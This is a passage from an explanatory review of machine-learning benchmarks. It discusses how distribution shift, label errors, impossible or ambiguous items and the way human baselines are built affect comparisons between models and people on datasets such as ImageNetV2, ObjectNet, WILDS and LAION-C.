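People lost 3 points on Amazon reviews, but they lost almost as much on new Wikipedia passages, where the kind of text had not changed. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the new questions and reference answers, for example from small differences in how much detail the answers included. Comparing scores with the new Wikipedia set, rather than with the original SQuAD questions, gives a better measure of the effect of the change in text. On that comparison, people lost only 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while the average model lost 12.5 and 15.9.

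Miller and colleagues looked for other explanations of the models' drops. Removing bad questions and answers from a sample of the Amazon data changed model scores by less than 0.1 points, so faulty questions did not cause the drop there. Based on the mix of answer types, such as names and numbers, models would lose 2 to 3 points on Reddit, but they lost 14. Reddit and Amazon questions more often required general knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, but this didn't account for the drops either.

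More varied training data helped some models. The researchers also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of these, Delphi, scored higher on the Reddit and Amazon test sets than any model trained on SQuAD alone, but still lower than people. Today's language models have trained on far more varied text than Delphi, so the 2020 drops can't be used to predict how they would do.

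### Newer models and corrected labels

Image models have also changed since 2020. Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 ImageNet-trained models, many of them recent, on ImageNetV2. When only one label per image counted as correct, the models' accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1. The researchers conclude that the drop comes largely from scoring images as if each had only one correct answer.

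That conclusion depends on labels from two different projects, one for each set of images. By those labels, 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones have several correct answers. Anzaku and colleagues cite much closer figures from the Shankar team, 30.0% and 34.4%. If the people who relabelled ImageNetV2 were more willing to accept extra labels, models received extra credit only on the new images, which would hide part of a real drop. Shankar and colleagues had the same people judge both sets, and all their models still lost 5 to 8 points. Some of the newer models may well have closed the gap, but showing that would require the same reviewers to label both sets.

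Reusing the 2020 labels could also understate the accuracy of newer models, because Shankar and colleagues accepted only answers that their reviewers had seen and approved. If a newer model gave a correct answer that none of the 72 older models or five people had given, that answer would count as wrong.

Labels matter even more for general-purpose models that work with both text and images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of the original ImageNet images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals that only an expert can tell apart. The table shows how four models scored on these images under the old and new labels. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's own labels, while the other three relied mainly on broader data.

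| Model | Accuracy with original labels (%) | Accuracy with corrected labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 |

Correcting the labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from almost 14 points to less than 8. GPT-4o is from 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. The scores also depend on how researchers match a model's free-form answer to one of ImageNet's classes. For LLaVA-OneVision, another model in the study, this choice changed accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 62.0%.

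These scores are all on the original photographs, so they don't show how much accuracy the models would lose on ImageNetV2, but they do reveal a problem with measuring that loss. On 1,894 images where the corrected label contradicts the original one, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time, against 38% for GPT-4o. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. A model like that gains accuracy on the original test set by repeating the mistakes, and may lose that gain on a new set with different mistakes. Part of its drop would then come from the old labels, not from recognising the new pictures less well.

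## What did human tests add to ObjectNet?

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed in unusual positions, because the photographs people share online mostly show things from familiar angles and in familiar places. A model can learn those patterns and still fail to recognize a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

### Photographing objects to order

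Mechanical Turk workers took the photographs at home with their phones. Each worker chose an object they owned from a short list of names. An app then randomly assigned a room, one of 50 rotations and a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The app generally showed no example pictures, because these might have led workers to pick similar-looking objects. An animated box on the screen turned to the required position, and the worker lined the object up with it.

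The researchers collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Six models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the photographs in those 113 classes than on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% right.

Barbu and colleagues told the people checking the photographs to reject only clear violations. Strict checkers would have thrown out whatever they found hard to recognise, which would have made the remaining set artificially easy for people. Lenient checking may let in more wrong labels, but the researchers found that each worker got either nearly all of their pictures right or nearly all of them wrong. A puzzling photograph from a reliable worker therefore probably shows the named object.

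An ObjectNet label names the object the photographer picked up, so it can be correct even if nobody could identify the object from the picture. It is therefore important to test whether people can recognize the objects in the images.

Barbu and colleagues made a target-trained reference for ObjectNet by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on half of the pictures in shared classes, but it reached only 50% accuracy on the rest. In BREEDS, the same kind of retraining brought ResNet-50 to between 77% and 86%. The ObjectNet result shows that at least half of the pictures contain enough information to identify the object, but it doesn't settle whether the other half do.

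### The first human score

Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary human score of about 95%, from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. The pictures that the annotators consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class or were taken from angles that hid what the object was. Barbu and colleagues don't report how many pictures the annotators saw or how they would have scored on ImageNet, so we can't calculate how much human scores drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

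The annotators' task was also easier than the models', because someone who lists everything in a kitchen will probably mention the labelled object, while a model normally gets one answer. But the models' scores fell by 40 to 45 points even when they had five guesses, so the number of guesses can't be the main explanation.

Other evidence shows that people cope well with rotation, one of ObjectNet's changes. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used computer-generated images of 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and offered two names for each. With unlimited time, people scored 98.0% on upright objects and 98.9% on rotated ones. Five image classifiers were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best scored only 70.1% on rotated ones.

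That comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, since the researchers chose almost half of the rotated images because another network had misclassified them. On the rotated images that the other network classified correctly, the best classifier scored 82%, while people still scored nearly 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 97.7% on all the rotated images, so not every model had this weakness even then.

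### Cutting out the labelled object

A typical ImageNet picture shows one object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show several, so a model can be marked wrong for naming an object other than the labelled one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that the original test therefore mixed the task of finding the labelled object with the task of recognising it.

To separate them, Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave models only the boxed areas. In a fuller version of the study, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), this raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with running the same code on whole pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

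Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because the original team had processed the images differently. Measured against the published scores, the gain was 10 to 15 points, which would mean that a quarter to a third of the original drop came from showing models the whole scene. Borji estimates that adding the full 30 points to the published scores would still leave a gap of at least 15 points.

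Cropping also enlarges the object, so the gain doesn't come only from removing clutter. Still, the gain shows that one can't treat the original 40 to 45 points as a measure of how badly models recognise objects from odd angles.

While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, objects almost covered by the hand holding them, and a pet food container identifiable only by its label. Some classes were easy to confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks. Borji concluded that many of the pictures are hard even for people, but did not test anyone, so the examples don't show how common such pictures are.

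### The Plymouth experiments

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), a study from the University of Plymouth, tested people on parts of ObjectNet in three experiments. The strongest model was CoCa, which was trained on images paired with text. The table shows scores on whole pictures.

| Experiment | Answers allowed | Viewing time | People (%) | CoCa (%) |
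|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten classes | 50 ms | 86 | 92 |
| 1 | Ten classes | 200 ms | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | People: any word; CoCa: 1,000 classes | 50 ms | 71 | 70 |
| 2 | People: any word; CoCa: 1,000 classes | Unlimited | 94 | 70 |
| 3 | Nine classes | 50 ms | 86 | 92 |

In the first experiment, 25 people sorted 600 pictures into ten classes. The researchers chose some classes that older models recognized well and some that they recognized poorly. CoCa matched people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The older models did much worse than people on plates, vases and baskets, even after the researchers retrained the models' last layers for the task.

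In the second experiment, people typed one word for the object that stood out. One group of 25 saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, and another group of 25 could look for as long as they liked. The group with unlimited time scored 24 points higher than CoCa.

That lead depends heavily on the list of answers. The third experiment used the same pictures but offered only nine classes, and CoCa's score rose from 70% to 92%. It could evidently tell a vase from eight alternatives in many pictures where it failed to pick "vase" from 1,000. People had no list, but the researchers accepted synonyms and longer answers such as "vase and flowers". The 24-point lead therefore reflects differences in naming and scoring as well as vision.

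The second experiment also repeated Borji's comparison, this time including people. Cutting out the object raised CoCa's score from 70% to 75%. For people who saw the picture only briefly, it raised the score from 71% to 83%. With unlimited time to look around the picture, people's scores rose only from 94% to 96%, so clutter hardly affected them.

The third experiment tested 398 people online. CoCa and one other model scored clearly higher than the average person, who again saw each picture for only 50 milliseconds. People did not classify ImageNet pictures in any of the experiments, so the study measures human accuracy on ObjectNet but not how much it drops from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

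### How the choice of pictures raised the human score

The Plymouth researchers used a filtered set of ObjectNet pictures, not a random sample. For the first experiment, they removed pictures where the object was blurred, partly hidden or partly out of the frame, or where something else was in the middle. For the other two, they also had eight volunteers name the objects beforehand, and kept only pictures where all eight gave the same name.

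This filter makes a high human score almost inevitable. Suppose half of a benchmark's pictures are easy, so that 98% of people name them correctly, and half are hard, so that only 60% do. The average human score is 79%. An easy picture passes the eight-person filter with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, while a hard one passes with probability 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. About 98% of the remaining pictures are therefore easy, so new participants will average about 97% on them.

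Now suppose 80% of the pictures are hard. The true human score is then 68%, but the score after the same filter is about 95%. Two benchmarks whose true human scores differ by 11 points would look almost the same after filtering. So the Plymouth score of 94% with unlimited time is compatible with a wide range of human scores on ObjectNet as a whole.

The researchers used the filter to remove mislabelled objects, which was reasonable. The selected pictures do contain the answer, so CoCa's errors on them are still real errors under the 1,000-class test. But the size of the human lead is biased, because the researchers selected pictures on which people succeed and did not do the same for models.

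The filter also weakens the study's answer to Borji about clutter. If a picture has several prominent objects, eight volunteers are unlikely to name the same one, so the filter probably removed many of the pictures where clutter would have confused people most.

### How long people need to look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, ran a much larger human test with less selection. They took 2,500 pictures each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering the same 50 classes, and cropped both sets around the labelled object. Cropping removes most of the clutter that Borji objected to, and including ImageNet properly tests people on the source dataset.

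Each online participant saw a picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled image, and then chose among the 50 classes. Seven people saw each picture at each of six durations. A picture's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which more than half of them classified it correctly. Because it measures difficulty for people, it doesn't change when models improve, unlike a measure based on models' mistakes.

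With seven people per duration, the measure is imprecise for any single picture. If 60% of people can recognise a picture at a given duration, most of a group of seven will still fail to recognise it 29% of the time. Averages over hundreds of pictures are more reliable.

In 200,382 judgements, people found ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally difficult. Mayo and colleagues also report almost no gap in human performance between the two datasets among either the easiest or the hardest pictures. The sorting method partly produces this second result, because the researchers used the same people's answers to sort the pictures by difficulty. The similar spread of difficulty before sorting is better evidence that the datasets are about equally hard for people.

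Twelve more people took the test in a laboratory on 200 of the pictures. With 10 seconds to look at each picture, they were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 percentage points better than the online participants. Mayo and colleagues suspect the online participants were more distracted.

These pictures had also gone through some selection. The ObjectNet crops had to be "centered and clear", and this check could have hidden some extra difficulty in ObjectNet because the ImageNet pictures faced no new check like it. The researchers later dropped 229 pictures, some because they were unrecognisable or mislabelled. Only 85 came from ObjectNet, so these removals can't have hidden much. The researchers also chose the 50 classes to be easy to tell apart. For example, they included padlocks but not combination locks.

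The viewing time people need to recognise a picture measures difficulty on the same scale for both datasets, so one can compare models on ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures that people find similarly hard. The table compares four models on the pictures people recognised in 17 milliseconds and on those they recognised only when they had 10 seconds. Two of the models were trained on ImageNet, and the other two are versions of CLIP, one built on a ResNet-50 and one on a larger network, ViT-L/14.

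| Model | 17 ms, ImageNet (%) | 17 ms, ObjectNet (%) | 10 s, ImageNet (%) | 10 s, ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 64.7 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 92.5 | 78.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 version (336-pixel input) | 98.1 | 96.6 | 73.9 | 70.1 |

If ObjectNet were harder for models only because its pictures are harder for everyone, the drops should mostly disappear in this comparison. ResNet-152 still loses 8 points on the easiest pictures and 42 on the hardest. The hardest group includes everything that took people more than a quarter of a second, so its ObjectNet pictures may be somewhat harder than its ImageNet ones. Such a difference is less likely to explain the 8-point drop on the easiest pictures, which people recognise almost instantly.

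The table also shows that a model can have a small drop in accuracy and still do badly on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 and the CLIP model of the same type both get about 27% of the hardest ObjectNet pictures right. That CLIP model drops only 7 points, compared with 38 for ResNet-50, but mainly because it was already bad at the hardest ImageNet pictures. The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP drops less than 4 points and gets 70% right.

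### Newer models on the whole pictures

Later models have closed much of the original gap without using Borji's boxes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that Meta's largest Perception Encoder model scored 88.2% on ObjectNet's 113 shared classes and 85.4% on ImageNet. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 88.0% and 85.0%. Both models had trained on billions of images paired with text, and they classified images by choosing among written class names.

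The ImageNet test covers all 1,000 classes, including the many breeds of dog, while this version of ObjectNet covers 113 kinds of household object, so the higher ObjectNet scores don't mean that odd angles have become easier than ordinary ones. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, the Meta model scored 79.0%.

The model's 88.2% and the seven annotators' 95% are not directly comparable, because the annotators listed the objects in a scene, while the model had to choose one class. Nobody appears to have tested people on a random sample of whole ObjectNet pictures with the same list of classes as the models, so the size of any remaining gap between models and people is unknown.

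## How are impossible and ambiguous items found?

An average human score doesn't show which items people got wrong. If people score 90% on a test, every item may be slightly difficult, or 90% of the items may be easy and the other 10% impossible. In the second case, 10% of the benchmark measures nothing. Researchers have to look at how people answered each item to tell the two cases apart.

### What ten answers can show

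Suppose ten people sort the same photographs into ten classes. The table shows their answers to four invented photographs.

| Label | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Wolf 9, dog 1 | Solvable item with a correct label |
| Cup | Bowl 9, cup 1 | Wrong label |
| Lizard | Lizard 5, snake 5 | Ambiguous item |
| Chair | Chair 2, boat 2, six other classes 1 each | Perhaps an impossible item |

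Nearly everyone agrees with the label "wolf". People agree with one another about the cup but not with its label, so whoever labelled the photograph probably made a mistake. The lizard photograph might show only a scaly tail, which could belong to either animal. The answers for the chair are as scattered as they would be if everyone had guessed. The photograph may not show enough to identify the object, or these ten people may lack the knowledge to identify it.

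People may agree on an answer that differs from the label even when the label is right. If a photograph of a cup is blurred, for example, they may choose "bowl" because they can't see the handle. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use the term "false lead" for a distortion that draws several observers to the same wrong answer. Researchers can check for one by showing people the sharp original. If people now answer "cup", the label is right and the blur misled them.

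Ambiguous items also look the same as impossible ones when there are only two classes to choose from, as in the BREEDS study. People will split about evenly whether they are guessing or see good reasons for both answers.

Ten answers can also mislead by chance:

- If half of all people would answer "lizard" and half "snake", ten people will still split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. The item then looks fairly clear.
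- If 70% of people can answer an item correctly, the right answer will get five votes or fewer about 15% of the time. A sound but difficult item then looks doubtful.
- If everyone guesses among ten classes, some class will get at least four votes about 13% of the time. An impossible item then seems to have a favourite answer.

Even when nine out of ten people answer an item correctly, the result is still compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. With 40 people per item, the mistake in the second example would happen less than 1% of the time. Collecting 40 answers for every item would be expensive, but researchers can collect ten for each and then ask 40 new people about the doubtful ones.

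### Ranking distortions by human accuracy

When a benchmark deliberately distorts its images, whole groups of items can become impossible. Xu and colleagues looked for the point at which this happens, using existing laboratory data in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes. The data covered 65 conditions, each a kind of distortion at a given strength, with four people per condition.

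The strength settings have no common scale, so one can't tell from them whether a certain amount of blur is worse than a certain amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions by how far they lower human accuracy. They converted each person's accuracy to log-odds and calculated a measure called Glass's delta:

Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / s,

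where s is the standard deviation of people's log-odds on undistorted images. Those log-odds averaged 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. If four people each score 50% under some distortion, their log-odds are 0 and Δ is (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or −7.6. If they score 1 in 16, the accuracy expected from guessing, Δ is about −17. Dividing by s doesn't affect the ranking, because s is the same for every condition. It expresses each drop as a multiple of the ordinary differences between people.

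Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores and found four bands. In the "reference" band, people do about as well as on undistorted images. Their accuracy is moderately lower in the "near-OOD" (out-of-distribution) band, lower still in the "far-OOD" band, and no better than chance in the "extreme-OOD" band. The far-OOD band is the least distinct, probably because few conditions fall in it.

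People beat chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. They did not beat chance in the other 11, which included the strongest blur, the strongest noise and pictures with only 1% of full contrast.

However, people can score above chance even when nearly all the pictures in a condition are impossible. Suppose they give 1,000 answers and get 8.5% right. That is significantly better than the 6.25% expected from guessing, but by the guessing formula used earlier for HumanVQA, they recognised only about 2% of the pictures, so the other 98% could be impossible.

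Conditions at chance level are of little use for measuring robustness. If the pictures no longer contain the answer, every model will score about 6%, however robust it is. Including such conditions in an average also makes the differences between models look smaller. Suppose a distortion has eight strengths, and people are at chance on the strongest three. One model scores 90% on the other five and another scores 70%, while both guess on the strongest three. Averaged over all eight, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. Xu and colleagues leave the extreme band out of their comparisons of human and model errors, since two observers who guess will agree only by luck. However, a human score at chance doesn't prove that the pictures lack the answer, as the X-ray study of patients' race showed.

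A score for a whole condition can also hide differences between its pictures. If accuracy is 50%, half of the pictures may be clear and the rest unreadable, or each picture may be readable for half of the people. Error consistency helps distinguish these cases because it is high when people fail on the same pictures. At 5% contrast, Xu and colleagues found exceptionally high error consistency between people, but when two people both failed on a low-contrast picture, they seldom gave the same wrong answer. This is what one would expect if some pictures were still readable and the rest were unreadable without leading people to a particular wrong answer.

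### When people cannot do the task

Most people can't find tumour tissue on a microscope slide, but a model trained on data from the target distribution can show that the task is solvable. Koh and colleagues used this method for several WILDS datasets.

Ideally, researchers would train one model on source data and another on the same amount of target data, then test both on the same target items. None of the WILDS datasets had enough target data for this, so Koh and colleagues mixed some target data into the training set instead. The table shows accuracy on target items that neither model had trained on.

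| Task | Trained on source data only (%) | Trained with some target data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue on slides from a new hospital | 71.0 | 82.9 |
| Find wheat heads in fields on new continents | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Identify land use in later satellite images (worst region) | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells in new experiments | 29.9 | 39.8 |

The extra training data came from one of the new hospital's ten slides. Scores varied a lot between training runs, but the average gain over ten runs was 12 points, about three times its standard error. An accuracy of about 83% is therefore possible on these slides, so the images can't fully explain why the source-trained model scored only 71%.

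The wheat results suggest that the target images are also harder. The model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images but 27.5 points lower on the new continents. Adding target data raised the score to 63.3%, recovering only half of the loss. On two sets of photographs from Maricopa in the United States, even the model with target data scored 49% and 35%. Koh and colleagues attribute these low scores to strong contrast in the photographs and wheat heads hidden under leaves. Some of the remaining loss may also come from having too little target data, so 63.3% is a lower limit on what is possible.

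A target-trained model can also score higher by using cues that no source-trained model could have learned. In the cell experiments, each treatment goes into a well, a small compartment of a plate, and the dataset has two photographs of each well. Koh and colleagues moved one photograph of each well into the training set and tested on the other. The model could therefore have learned to recognise a particular well, for instance by its brightness, without learning what the treatment does to cells. They avoided this problem with the tissue images by moving a whole slide into the training set and testing on different slides.

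Models can take a different shortcut on satellite images. They performed worst in Africa, where the mix of land uses differs greatly from other regions, with many more single residential units and fewer recreational facilities. A model trained on recent African images may score higher than one that wasn't because it has learned which land uses are common there, even if it recognizes them no better. Comparing the two models on a test set with equal numbers of each land use could check this.

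Even a near-perfect score may not show that every item contains its answer. The top entrants in an earlier competition based on the same cell experiments were almost always right, but they had more detailed images and some labels from the target experiments. They also used elimination to work out some answers, since each treatment normally appears only once per experiment, but a model that sees one image at a time can't do this.

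Training on target data sometimes makes almost no difference. Koh and colleagues trained a model on records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. The model did worst on stops of Black pedestrians and stops in the Bronx. Training only on those groups changed its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, by less than half a percentage point. Koh and colleagues suggest that these groups' records may be noisier, and that better predictions may require information the records lack. That is plausible, but they tried only one simple kind of model, and a stronger one might have predicted better from the same records.

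### Puzzles without a solution

For some tasks, researchers can prove that an item is impossible without testing anyone on it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models trained to reason step by step solve puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more pairs.

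Models' scores fell to zero as the number of pairs grew, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was limited. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. The original study had counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Lawsen writes that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model recognising this. The instructions asked for a complete list of moves, so a model that did notice could not get credit.

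In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that these need a four-person boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They don't mention that the dropped puzzles had no solution. They also argue that their main finding still holds, because most of the models' failures begin at three pairs. Puzzles of that size can be solved in only 11 moves, so impossible items can't explain those failures.

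*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable puzzles. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which allow few routes to the solution. These failures were real, but the size of the puzzle did not cause them.

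A simple program could have found the impossible puzzles before the test. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly. A human baseline would have been weaker evidence, because a puzzle that people fail to solve may still have a solution. Unsolvable puzzles can still be fair items if "no solution" counts as an answer.

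### Which items should count?

Once researchers have found the doubtful items, they can drop them, accept more than one answer or report them separately. Dropping a puzzle with no solution does no harm, but it is riskier to drop photographs because people failed on them, since some may be solvable.

Suppose every target item is sound, and any given person has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. Researchers collect ten answers per item and remove the items with five or fewer correct answers. They lose 15% of the items unnecessarily, and the average human score on the rest is 74%. The extra 4 points are due to luck and would disappear if new people answered the remaining items. If people score 74% on the unfiltered source items, this filter hides a real drop of 4 points.

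Researchers can avoid this error by choosing items with one group of people and measuring the human score with another. They should also choose source and target items by the same rule. But a second group doesn't remove the preference for items that people find easy, so the Plymouth selection of ObjectNet pictures still favoured people.

One way to reduce this bias is to keep an item if either people or a model trained on the target distribution can solve it. The rule must require more than one correct answer, because if 20 models guess independently among ten classes, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be right about an impossible item.

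Accepting several labels for an ambiguous item is usually better than dropping the item, as with the relabelled ImageNet pictures. If a photograph shows only a scaly tail, both "lizard" and "snake" are reasonable answers. It is harder to decide whether to accept "bowl" for the blurred cup. Accepting it makes sense if the aim is to test for the most reasonable reading of the blurred picture. But if the aim is to find out who can recognise the object despite the blur, accepting "bowl" would count a mistake as correct. Extra labels also make guessing more successful, since two accepted answers out of ten give a guesser a 20% chance.

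Reporting scores by subset keeps all the items and lets readers see how much a result depends on the doubtful ones. Suppose a model scores 97% on source items, nearly all of which are clear to people, and is then tested on 1,000 target items.

| Target items | Number | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to people | 800 | 92 |
| People disagree | 150 | 40 |
| People seem to guess | 50 | 8 |
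| All | 1,000 | 80 |

The model drops 17 points overall but only 5 on items that people find clear. Those 5 points are good evidence that the model is brittle. The other 12 come from items whose answers people couldn't settle, so attributing them to the model would first require a target-trained reference or a closer look at the labels. The subsets are less useful for comparing the model with people, because the researchers used people's answers to decide which items were clear.

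## What happens to the check when models match people on distorted images?

In 2018, people recognised most kinds of distorted photograph better than well-known image classifiers did. By 2021, the best models outperformed people on most of them. This makes a human baseline less useful, because comparing a model with people who score lower can't show that the model is brittle.

### How people lost their lead

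Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three ImageNet-trained networks on images with twelve kinds of distortion. Each image belonged to one of 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car or chair. Participants saw it for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a class. The researchers kept the exposure short to limit what people could gain from slower processing, since the networks process an image in a single pass.

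People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with reversed colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and on two distortions that alter spatial frequencies, and much better on noise, blur, rotation and several others. As the distortions got stronger, the networks increasingly repeated a few answers, and ResNet-152 labelled nearly every very noisy picture a bottle.

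The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a large margin, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network scored at chance on uniform noise, which makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. Two more networks each trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise, and they scored 11% to 14% on the kind left out, where chance is 6.25%. Networks trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the noisy pictures still contained enough information to classify them.

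Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected new answers for the same twelve distortions and added five datasets of sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The collection, called model-vs-human, contains 85,120 judgements from 90 people. Several people saw each picture, so researchers can compare people and models one picture at a time.

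The most accurate of the 52 models, Noisy Student, had trained on 300 million images and averaged 82.9% on the distorted pictures. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images, averaged 55.9%. People scored higher than ResNet-50 but lower than the second-best model, which averaged 73.3%. Training on more data helped more than improving the network design. Models led on 12 of the 17 datasets, while people led on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

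The researchers left out every distortion strength at which people averaged below 20%. This rule favours people, if anything, so it can't explain the models' lead. People saw the images only briefly, which may explain part of the lead, because people usually do better with more time, as the HumanVQA results showed.

### Why blur and noise stopped being new

A test measures how well a model handles new distortions only if the model wasn't trained on them. ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of this kind, adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage to ImageNet photographs. Most of these distortions are new to a model trained only on ImageNet. But many newer models were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurred, grainy and badly compressed photographs are common.

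If a web-trained model beats people on noisy pictures, it may have learned to cope with new distortions, or it may simply have seen a lot of noise in training, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem in 2021. They thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of their stranger distortions, but likely to have seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than models trained on ImageNet had. The retraining experiment from 2018 shows why such exposure matters, because training on a distortion was enough to make an ordinary network better than people at it, even though the same network failed on a slightly different kind of noise.

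### Six new distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the novelty with distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. The benchmark takes its name from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that many models train on. It uses these six distortions:

- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour.
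- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 test pictures. They removed photographs that showed objects from two of the classes. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision model, ViT-B, fell to chance, and spaced the other levels to produce a gradual decline. These settings leave room for future models to improve, but they make average scores somewhat arbitrary. For instance,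 adding a level at which only people fail would lower the human average but add no information about the easier pictures.

Nineteen students took the test in a laboratory and gave 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier studies, and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. They practised on clean photographs and on other distortions, so they didn't learn the test distortions in advance. Each person saw 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, and about six people saw each distortion.

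### Were the pictures really new to the models?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. This shows that the old distortions are familiar, but it doesn't show that the new ones are absent from LAION, since people post photo mosaics and glitch art online.

Second, models scored lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where many scored about equally well. Their scores on LAION-C were also more spread out. Low scores are weak evidence that the distortions were new to the models, though, because a distortion can also be hard when it destroys the information in the picture.

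Third, they measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance. It runs two sets of pictures through a network and compares the average and spread of the resulting features. A larger distance means the features of the two sets differ more. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This is the most direct of the three comparisons, but it describes whole collections, so it can't rule out that LAION contains some pictures like those in the test.

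These results make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. They provide less evidence about the two models with the highest overall scores, which belong to the EVA family and were trained on other collections. The EVA models also learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with distortions that cover the object. If so, the models had already learned to cope with missing parts, even though the distorted pictures were new to them.

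### Could anyone solve them?

Even strong models did badly on some of the distortions, so the researchers checked whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) a large model, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied, and used it as a target-trained reference. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, next to the scores of people and of the best model without such training, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

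| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) | ViT-H before fine-tuning (%) | ViT-H after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
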